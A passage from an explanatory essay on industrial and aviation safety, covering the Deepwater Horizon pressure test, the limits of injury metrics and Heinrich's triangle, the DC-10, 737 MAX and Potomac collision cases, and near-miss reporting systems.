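BP responded quickly. It brought in a team of in-house specialists, and ten days after the kick it sent its Gulf drilling staff a list of lessons. BP told them to discuss any change in the readings at once, however subtle, and not to be afraid of false alarms. John Guide, who led BP's operations team for the well, told BP's supervisors on the rig to "up their game". He also asked Transocean's rig manager how the crew could get better at spotting hazards. The manager consulted the crew and replied that "none of us could come up with anything we are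 not already doing".

Paying more attention was sensible advice, but it was a symptom fix because it didn't make kicks easier to see. The driller had to set the alarms on the monitoring screens by hand and could switch them off. The crew also had to do basic calculations by hand. The sensors that measured the fluid in the tanks were so unreliable that people sometimes used a nut on a string instead. BP was already sending live data from the rig to a room in Houston, but hadn't assigned anyone to watch it. BP expected to finish a better monitoring system in 2013.

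Guide wanted the extra vigilance to last until the rig left Macondo, but he later conceded that it had lasted only until the negative pressure test. The crew had some reason to relax at that stage, because an earlier study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf had found only one that happened while a well was being sealed. But the Sedco 711's crew had relaxed for much the same reason.

### How a failed test became a pass

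The test at Macondo took most of the afternoon and evening of 20 April. The crew could read the pressure in two pipes, the drill pipe and a narrower one called the kill line. The National Commission compares them to two straws in one glass of water. Both pipes led into the same well, so their pressures should have matched.

| Time | What the crew did | What happened | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
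| Just before 5 p.m. | Let the pressure out of the drill pipe, then closed it | Fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 | Fall to 0 and stay there |
| About 5:25 | Tightened a leaking seal and tried again | About 15 barrels of water came out, and the pressure rose to at least 773 psi | 3 to 5 barrels, then 0 psi |
| Just before 6 | Let the pressure out through the kill line | Drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi over the next 30 to 40 minutes | 0 psi |
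| From about 6:40 | Tested the kill line instead | No flow for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi | 0 psi in both pipes |

The leaking seal could have explained the first failure. Once the crew had fixed it, the only remaining explanation was that oil and gas were getting past the cement. Later analysis showed that the crew would have seen roughly the same 1,400 psi with no cement at the bottom of the well.

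According to the BP staff who were there, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, instead attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy fluid in the riser pressed down on the rubber seal below it and pushed pressure into the well. He told BP's two supervisors, "this happens all the time", and the driller said that he had seen it too. Anderson and the driller died in the explosion. Transocean disputes BP's version of the conversation, but the commission's investigators found no evidence against it. Every industry expert they consulted said that there is no such effect. Even if there were, the pressure would have gone away when the crew let it out.

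Donald Vidrine, one of the BP supervisors, wasn't satisfied at first. He kept asking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny, and he insisted on testing the kill line. When nothing flowed from that pipe, everybody apparently agreed that the well had passed. Something had probably blocked the pipe. To separate the mud from the seawater, BP had used a thick fluid made from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock. Nobody seems to have tested the fluid for this use. BP chose it to avoid having to dispose of the leftovers as hazardous waste, since it could legally dump them in the sea once they had been through the well.

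The supervisors had little guidance. BP's instructions gave no expected readings, no definition of a pass and no plan for a failure, and neither BP nor Transocean had trained its people to interpret the test. US regulators didn't require the test. BP also had no rule that its supervisors should call the engineers on shore about an odd result, and several of those engineers said afterwards that they would have insisted on more testing. A week later, one of the supervisors defended the bladder effect in an email, and Pat O'Bryan, BP's head of drilling in the Gulf, replied with several lines of question marks.

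After the test, the crew kept replacing mud with seawater, and the well began to flow. At about 9:30 they stopped the pumps because of another strange pressure reading and discussed it for around ten minutes without closing the well. Mud reached the rig floor shortly after 9:40, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

### What the injury figures measured

O'Bryan was on the rig during the test. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, reported that BP and Transocean executives had flown out that day partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that made anyone miss a day of work. Their tour passed through the cabin where the crew was running the test. One Transocean executive saw that the drillers were confused about something and asked two senior colleagues to stay and help, and they fixed the leaking seal.

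The congratulations were deserved, but only for personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls and crushed fingers. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. Precautions against everyday injuries, such as gloves and handrails, don't strengthen the cement at the bottom of a well. BP judged its people mainly on personal safety. Safety was at the top of Guide's 2009 performance review, but the measure was the number of recordable injuries.

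BP had made this mistake before. In March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP then paid for an independent panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to review its five US refineries. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel's main conclusion was that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" its improved injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too.

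BP did act on the panel's advice, and in 2009 an independent expert reported that the company was making good progress on process safety, according to Petroleum News. But BP had been slower to change its drilling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP had developed a stronger system for managing risk after Texas City, but that Macondo didn't benefit from it. The Board (2012) had already found that Transocean, the trade associations and the regulators largely relied on injury figures offshore, as BP did.

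### Heinrich's triangle

An old theory made the injury figures look more useful than they were. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American safety specialist who had studied insurance records, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. His original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio.

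Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates two claims that the triangle combines. The first is that minor accidents are more common than serious ones. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) points out that the national statistics of most countries show this. The second claim, that reducing minor accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion, is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first.

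Suppose a plant has 300 small incidents a year. Of these, 290 are slips and falls, which can't cause an explosion, and 10 are gas leaks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The expected number of explosions per year is

(290 × 0) + (10 × 0.001) = 0.01.

If the managers prevent 200 of the slips, the number of incidents falls by two thirds but the risk of an explosion doesn't change. Preventing five of the gas leaks instead would halve that risk, even though the number of incidents would fall by less than 2 percent.

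So the second claim holds only when small and large accidents have the same causes and managers reduce those causes. This is sometimes the case. For example, a fall from a ladder may bruise one worker and kill another, so fewer falls should mean fewer deaths.

Many safety specialists think that reducing minor accidents often doesn't reduce major ones in proportion. Manuele (2017) calls the proportional reduction a myth. Marriott, in *Triangular fallacy*, argues that minor accidents have few if any causal links to major ones, and that work on the minor ones takes attention away from the real dangers. A former safety director at General Motors said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards that killed workers there in the 1980s had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. Senior managers were hard to convince because they believed in the accident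 triangle, which ties major accidents to minor ones.

The best evidence on the other side is *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which used records from more than 25,000 workplaces. Those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later, though the ratio of minor to severe injuries depended on how the researchers graded severity. This suggests a high injury rate is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that lowering the rate will prevent deaths, because a badly run workplace may have more of both. The study is also weak evidence about blowouts, which are too rare to affect its results much.

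The small failures on the Deepwater Horizon that shared causes with the blowout were kicks, which are unplanned flows of fluid into the well. Kicks can be counted even when nobody is hurt, and the Chemical Safety Board's 2016 report discusses them as a possible measure of process safety. If BP had judged the rig by how quickly its crew noticed kicks, executives would have had less reason to celebrate its safety record, because the crew took 30 minutes to notice one in March.

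### Drift or cost-cutting?

There is a good case that people simply cut corners to save money, rather than normalizing deviance. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day. Macondo was at least 38 days late, and BP had spent more than $142 million on a well that it had planned to drill for $96 million. The National Commission lists nine decisions that increased the risk. All nine had a safer alternative, and seven of the decisions saved time. For example, Halliburton's engineer recommended more centralizers, devices that keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Guide objected that they might get stuck and that they would take ten hours to install, which would have cost about $220,000 for the rig alone.

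But the investigators chose those nine decisions knowing that the well had blown out, so the decisions can't show how often BP made similar choices on wells that turned out fine. Almost everyone the investigators asked denied feeling unusual pressure to hurry. The commission still thought it reasonable to infer that the delays and overspending had influenced people, perhaps unconsciously. That inference seems fair for the decisions made on shore, where the list of risks for the well covered only time and cost.

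Cost is a weaker explanation for how the crew handled the pressure test. They spent hours on it and ran it more than once. Stopping work for a ten-minute call to Houston would have cost less than $4,000 in rig time, and they could have called without stopping. The commission thinks that people began by assuming the cement was good and kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves it was. The Chemical Safety Board also found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

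In *Disastrous Decisions*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins goes further than most investigators by asking why the bad decisions made sense to the people who made them, according to a review published by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. His explanation for the pressure test includes confirmation bias, groupthink and the normalization of warnings, in which people find a reason, such as "this happens all the time," to treat an alarming sign as ordinary.

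Even so, Macondo differs somewhat from what Vaughan found at NASA. NASA came to formally accept damage over several years, while the Macondo crew explained away a reading in a single evening. If Anderson really had seen the same thing on other wells, crews may have been getting used to failed tests for years, but no records show it.

Vaughan's idea fits BP's engineers on shore better, at least in the looser sense of a bad habit that people stop noticing. They changed the plan for sealing the well at least four times in the last nine days, by email and in conversation, without formally assessing the risks. One supervisor on the rig said it wasn't unusual to get changes this way. The engineers had also known for years that Halliburton's engineer tended to leave lab tests of the cement until the last minute, and had worked around it. Unlike NASA's rules, BP's didn't require an outside review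 at this stage.

Each of these problems needed its own remedy. Bonuses that depended less on drilling speed might have changed the decision about the centralizers, but probably not the interpretation of the test. To judge the test correctly, the supervisors needed a written definition of failure and a second opinion from someone who wasn't already looking for a reason to pass the well. After the blowout, BP apparently began requiring its rig crews to call shore about every negative pressure test, even if the result looked normal.

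## Why have some quick responses to aviation warnings failed to stop the next crash?

Flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago, but some of the worst crashes since then followed a clear warning, and in two of the best-known cases the authorities had responded to that warning within days. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds a fault in a type of aircraft, and airlines must obey the directive to keep flying that aircraft.

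### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, a wide-body jet made by McDonnell Douglas, blew off over Windsor, Ontario, shortly after the plane left Detroit. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still at full pressure, so part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had practised in a simulator how to steer a DC-10 with its engines, and he landed the plane. All 67 people on board survived.

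Many aircraft doors work like a bath plug, with the pressure inside holding them shut. The DC-10's cargo door opened outwards, so its latches had to hold it against the pressure. An electric motor closed the latches, and then a baggage handler pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins into place and shut a small vent. If the latches hadn't closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle, leaving the vent open so that the plane couldn't pressurise. In Detroit the latches didn't close fully, but the handler forced the handle down with his knee. This bent the linkage and shut the vent, so the door looked locked.

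Within a month, the NTSB recommended two changes. The first was to make it physically impossible to close the handle and vent unless the pins were in place. The second was to put vents in the cabin floor, so that if a door came off, air could escape and the floor would survive. The floor vents were the broader fix, because they would also protect the plane if something else, such as a bomb, made the hole.

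The FAA's regional office had started work on an airworthiness directive. But within days of the blowout, FAA administrator John Shaffer and Jackson McGowen, the head of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, agreed that the company would handle the repairs through service bulletins. These are a manufacturer's instructions to airlines, and they didn't have the force of a directive. The deal became known as the "gentleman's agreement". The bulletins called for better wiring to the latch motors, a small window for checking a locking pin, and later a metal plate to stop the linkage from bending. The FAA considered the floor vents impractical and didn't require them.

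Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor Convair, thought this wasn't enough. Two weeks after the blowout he wrote a memo predicting that DC-10 cargo doors would come open again over the next twenty years, and that this would usually destroy the plane. Convair's managers didn't pass the warning on, partly because they worried Convair would have to pay for the changes.

In December 1972, McDonnell Douglas delivered a DC-10 to Turkish Airlines. Factory records showed that workers had fitted the metal plate, but they hadn't, and they had adjusted the pins wrongly. On 3 March 1974, a baggage handler at Orly airport in Paris closed the rear cargo door, and the handle went down without much force. Nobody looked through the little window. Nobody had told the handler what it was for, and he couldn't read the notice beside it. The door blew off a few minutes after take-off. The rear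 cabin had been nearly empty over Windsor, but this time it was full, and the floor collapsed far enough to disable the controls. All 346 people on board died.

Replacing the gentleman's agreement with a directive might not have saved this plane, because its records listed the work as done. Somebody had to inspect the door itself. The floor vents would have given the crew a much better chance even with a badly adjusted door. After Paris, the FAA ordered changes to the DC-10's locks, and in 1975 it ordered the makers of wide-body jets to protect their floors from a sudden loss of pressure.

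### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To make the plane handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, stop when the pilot corrected it, and start again five seconds later.

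During development, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement per push from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The tail could move less than 5 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected pushes could take it to its limit.

Few people at the FAA knew about this change. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing staff did most of this work for the MAX, including the safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and respond in about four seconds, but in one of its own simulator tests, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

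Some people defend delegation because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part itself, and because flying became safer during the decades when it relied on manufacturers' staff. But delegation works only if the manufacturer tells the regulator what has changed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. So the case involved misconduct as well as honest mistakes like those Vaughan described at NASA.

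The first warning in service came on 28 October 2018, when a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew used two switches to cut power to the tail's motor and finished the flight. They reported some of the warnings they saw, but not that they had to use the switches. The next morning, the same plane crashed into the sea with a different crew, killing 189 people.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It described the symptoms without naming MCAS and told pilots to follow an existing checklist that included the two switches. In December, FAA staff estimated that unless Boeing changed the plane, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

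The same estimate helps explain why waiting seemed tolerable. It covered a fleet that was expected to reach about 4,800 planes, each flying for up to 45 years. Only about 300 were in service that winter, so the expected number of crashes in the next four months was roughly

15 ÷ (4,800 × 45) × 300 × (4 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 in 100. But this depended on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope. Two crews were known to have faced the fault in service so far, and one of them had crashed. Neither had seen the new directive, so it was reasonable to hope that later crews would do better, but nothing in the record supported a figure as high as 99 percent.

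On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. The pilots did use the two switches, and then had to move the tail by hand with a wheel. But the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time it is triggered, and can't overpower the pilot. Unlike the checklist, these changes protect a plane whose crew is slow or confused.

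### Close encounters over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the river's east bank at a maximum of 200 feet, and the jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach path crossed the route. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an urgent report published six weeks later, reported that a helicopter at 200 feet directly over the bank would be about 75 feet below a jet on that approach, and closer if it flew further out over the water.

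The FAA had first published its chart of the helicopter routes in 1986, in response to an earlier near miss. In that near miss, the tower cleared an airliner and a helicopter to take off at about the same time, and the airliner stopped about 130 feet from the river, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the crash. The routes hardly changed after 1986. FAA staff testified that the routes weren't designed to keep helicopters away from planes, but three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published altitude would keep them clear of planes.

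People often cite 15,214 near misses at the airport before the crash. The figure is real, but it counts something broader. It comes from FAA radar data on 944,179 airline departures and arrivals between October 2021 and December 2024:

| Horizontal distance between plane and helicopter | Vertical distance | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) | Less than 400 feet | 15,214 | 390.1 |
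| Less than 600 feet | Less than 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Less than 1,500 feet | Less than 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

The 15,214 encounters include the two smaller groups. No minimum distance applied if a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and had agreed to stay clear of it. Otherwise, the aircraft had to be at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The radar data can't show which rule applied, but many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine and legal. The 85 closest encounters are better evidence of danger, and even those happened about twice a month.

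In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the later crash. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. Members recalled raising the idea again in later years, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB couldn't find any written record of the requests or the replies, so it's unclear who turned them down or whether that person considered the collision risk.

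In 2022 the group asked for a much smaller change, marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care there. The aircraft later collided at one of them. The FAA's chart office made the changes to helicopter zones that the group had proposed in response to noise complaints, but it rejected the hotspots because that term applied only to movements on the ground.

Meanwhile, pilots and controllers dealt with each encounter as it came. In April 2024, an airline pilot reported a collision alert while coming in to land, with a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot changed the rate of descent, landed normally, and suggested that the airport needed better separation. Hundreds of corrections like this each took a few seconds, but none of them moved the helicopter route.

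### How the tower came to rely on pilots' eyes

The airport was so busy that controllers wanted helicopter pilots to take responsibility as early as possible for avoiding planes. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". A pilot would say that the plane was in sight and ask for "visual separation", and the controller would agree. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by NTSB chair Homendy, includes the board's full analysis, which cites Vaughan and describes this practice as an example of normalization of deviance. One Army instructor admitted to sometimes saying he had a plane in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. In November 2024, FAA inspectors noticed that controllers were telling airline crews that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had said so.

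The habit broke FAA rules, which required pilots to see the other aircraft first, but it had always worked, so neither side had much reason to question it.

On the night of the crash, one controller was handling both planes and helicopters, although enough staff were available to split the job. When he warned the helicopter about the jet, the helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost immediately that he had the jet in sight. The NTSB thinks the pilot was probably looking at one of several other planes approaching a different runway. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within permitted tolerances, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

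### Who was looking at the data?

An automated FAA system that searched radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near collision. Other radar data could have shown the FAA that helicopters often flew too high. On the stretch of Route 4 that included the crash site, 260 of 523 flights went above the altitude limit at some point, but nobody had used the data to check this before the crash.

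The other organisations knew less. The Army didn't collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, although Defense Department policy required it to. An Army official said the department hadn't provided the money. The brigade's pilots hadn't filed a single hazard report in the year before the crash. The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports but couldn't see the FAA's radar data, and the pilots' and controllers' unions didn't know of any increased risk.

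Before the crash, one standard measure would have made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when a collision is close. It gave 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system doesn't give them to a plane descending below 900 feet, because there would be too many false alarms, so the measure didn't cover the last part of the approach, where the helicopters and planes were closest together. Milder warnings still worked at that height, but about half the airliners using the airport didn't record them.

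An FAA order required officials to review the helicopter charts every year, and a proper review might have found the conflict. The FAA couldn't produce a record of any such review for Washington. But under the order, officials only had to check whether the charts were accurate and still useful. Nobody was required to count close encounters, and the FAA had no agreed definition of a close encounter.

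### What has changed since the crash

In January 2026, the board determined the probable cause, published in full in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. The board first blamed the FAA, which had put a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, hadn't regularly reviewed the routes or the data, and hadn't acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew about altimeter errors.

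The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several deal with the missing analysis. The board wants the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved when one happens. It also wants the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data.

The FAA has ended the most dangerous arrangement. It restricted helicopter flights immediately after the crash, and in March 2025 it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. In January 2026 it issued a rule restricting the use of runway 33 when helicopters are nearby, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA has also audited its helicopter charts nationwide and temporarily reduced the number of planes landing at Reagan National each hour.

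Progress on the data has been less clear. The FAA has started using radar data to look for conflicts around the country, but its first national analysis, in April 2025, left out Reagan National, which was supposed to get a separate review. In January 2026 the FAA said it had analysed helicopter traffic there in depth, but the NTSB hadn't received the analysis when it finished its report. Homendy complained at a Senate hearing in February that the FAA still hadn't produced a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

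Congress has been working on a different gap. Planes in busy airspace must broadcast their position, but they don't have to carry equipment that shows pilots the broadcasts from other aircraft. Homendy said the NTSB had recommended such equipment 17 times since 2006. In a simulation of the crash, it would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they got. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a deal that would require the equipment by 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*). The rule would also cover military aircraft, except on high-security missions (ABC News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*). Congress hadn't yet voted on it.

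### Temporary repairs and unread data

With the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, the authorities knew within weeks roughly what was wrong and what a lasting repair would involve. Starting with a simpler, temporary fix was reasonable, but they were wrong to let the planes keep flying with it without setting a firm date for the permanent repair or realistically testing whether the temporary one worked. The DC-10 fix relied on a baggage handler looking through a small window that nobody had explained to him, and the MAX fix relied on pilots working through a checklist while their plane was diving. Inspectors could have checked the door on every DC-10, and the FAA could have tested the MAX checklist on ordinary crews in a simulator before relying on it.

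Neither step would have helped in Washington, where there was no official repair to test. The evidence was spread across several databases, and no rule set how many close encounters were too many or who had to act on them. Controllers understood the danger but couldn't move the route, and the officials with that power weren't required to look at the numbers. A deadline helps only if someone has the job of counting the encounters and the authority to act on them. The repair wasn't especially difficult, since the FAA took the dangerous stretch of Route 4 off its charts 44 days after the crash, about twelve years after the controllers first asked.

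## When does reporting small failures make an industry safer?

US aviation set up its national reporting system after a crash that closely resembled another crew's near miss. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, when its pilots and the controllers misunderstood each other about how soon the plane could descend. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a controller in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). The NTSB discovered the near miss while investigating the TWA crash, according to *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016).

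### From a pilot's report to an alert

In April 1976 the FAA and NASA launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings sooner. A report goes through six steps:

1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or member of the ground staff describes something they did or saw that might have put a flight at risk. Nobody has to report.
2. The report goes to NASA. The FAA pays for the system, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules, so they have good reason not to confess to it. NASA has no power to punish anyone, as the FAA points out in its own account of the system.
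3. NASA removes the names and anything else that could identify the reporter.
4. The reporter gets what the FAA calls limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still put it on record. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, didn't break the rule on purpose, and has no other violation from the past five years. Crimes and accidents get no protection.
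5. NASA's analysts look for hazards in the reports and send alerts to whoever can deal with them, such as the FAA or an airport.
6. Those people decide whether to change anything. NASA can't make them.

If this system had existed in October 1974, NASA might have warned TWA in time. But an analyst would still have had to recognize that the confusion one crew reported could endanger everyone else flying into Dulles.

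People trusted the promise of confidentiality. In its first 20 years, the system received more than 338,000 reports without revealing any reporter's identity, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). NASA also sent out more than 2,500 alerts in that time, or roughly one for every 135 reports. The number of reports had passed 1.3 million by July 2016 (Connell, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 2016).

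The promise of confidentiality also limits follow-up, because nobody can call the pilot with more questions once NASA has removed the name from a report. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on the alert process, describes the limits that come with immunity and confidentiality as both a major obstacle to improving the system and an integral part of it. It adds that annual reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, and that the FAA and NASA had recently evaluated the system and found it needed improvement.

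### Data that nobody has to volunteer

Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. Fifty reports about one runway might mean that it's dangerous, or that the pilots who use it are conscientious about reporting. People also don't report problems they have come to see as normal.

On 5 March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach that pilots call a "slam dunk". It ran off the end of the runway, went through a 14-foot metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The approach had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* cites the accident as a clear example of normalization of deviance.

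A pilot who is used to coming in too fast may not think to report it. Airlines can find such landings without a report through flight-data monitoring, in which software searches recordings of ordinary flights for those that were too fast, too steep or otherwise outside the airline's limits. These programmes grew out of NASA's safety reporting system, according to Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems*. The recordings show how often pilots come in too fast, but usually not why, so airlines still need the pilots' own accounts.

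Aviation also has an investigator that doesn't answer to the regulator. In the mid-1970s, Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The board can therefore blame the FAA in public, as it did after the Washington collision. If the FAA had been the only investigator of that crash, it would have had to decide whether to blame itself for the helicopter route.

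### How much of the improvement came from reporting?

The most often cited figure is the 83 percent fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. It comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government and industry experts who choose the most useful safety improvements and get airlines to adopt them voluntarily. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes the fall to the team's work, but an FAA account published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

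Even the team's share was only partly due to reporting. In those years the team worked mostly from past accidents, and it began using data from ordinary flights later. Much of the 83 percent therefore came from studying crashes rather than learning from near misses.

Luck could account for some of it too, because fatal crashes are so rare. A drop from six crashes in one period to one in the next is also a fall of 83 percent. If the risk hadn't changed at all, each of the seven crashes would be equally likely to land in either period, and the chance of at most one landing in the second would be

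(1 + 7) ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.06,

or 1 in 16. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole improvement, however, because it lasted. After February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a crash that killed dozens of people.

Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, and Alexander Wang looked at the question from another side in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). If small failures lead to large ones, the airlines with the most minor incidents should also have the most deaths. To check, they needed a fair measure of deaths, and they used the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight:

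*Q* = *V* ÷ *N*,

where *N* is the number of flights and *V* adds up the share of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills everybody counts as 1, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. US domestic jets had a *V* of 7.63 over about 55 million flights between 1987 and 1996, so the risk was about 1 in 7 million.

They then compared *Q* with the rate of non-fatal events at each major US airline from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly fewer deaths.

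The correlation is not good evidence that incidents protect passengers. The US had only about ten passenger airlines of that size, and with ten, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction before statisticians usually rule out chance. The deaths were also mostly a matter of luck. Barnett and Wang calculate that an airline averaging one fatal accident per decade has a 37 percent chance of having none in a given decade. Their result does rule out ranking airlines' safety by their minor incidents, but they still want safety staff to learn whatever they can from each incident.

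Another of their findings better supports sharing lessons. On domestic flights, the risk was about 1 in 8 million in rich democracies and 1 in 500,000 in developing countries. But on routes between the two groups, airlines from both had the same risk, about 1 in 600,000. The airports, terrain and traffic control seem to matter more than which airline is flying. If an airline doesn't share a hazard it finds, its competitors have to discover it themselves when they fly the same approach.

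### Why good wards can have more errors

One reason an incident count is hard to interpret is that it combines two quantities:

recorded errors = errors made × share of them that come to light.

Suppose one hospital ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 80 percent of them, while another makes 40 and reports only 10 percent. The safer ward then has 16 errors on record and the more dangerous one has 4. A manager who gave a prize for the fewest recorded errors would give it to the more dangerous ward and teach the safer one to keep quiet about its errors.

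Edmondson (1996) found this by accident in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Medical investigators, working separately from her, looked for errors over six months in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They checked patients' charts every day, visited the units and took confidential reports. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson surveyed 289 staff about their units, and 159 replied.

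Investigators found more errors in the units that rated their nurse managers most highly. The correlation between errors and the manager's coaching was 0.74. It was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. You'd expect this pattern if good managers made people more willing to talk about errors, rather than more careless.

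Another researcher, who hadn't seen the error figures or the survey, watched the units at work and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

Eight units is a tiny sample, and Edmondson says her data can't separate the errors people made from the errors they found. So nobody knows whether the open units were safer, but they were at least in a position to become safer. In one case she describes, a patient who should have been getting heparin, which prevents clots, had a bag of lidocaine hanging instead. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient over more than 24 hours before an evening nurse noticed.

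The same explanation may apply to aviation. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major US airlines, while the risk to passengers fell by two-thirds, according to Barnett and Wang. Perhaps flying had more small problems and fewer deadly ones, but it seems at least as likely that people had begun reporting more of what went wrong.

### Which near misses do airlines learn from?

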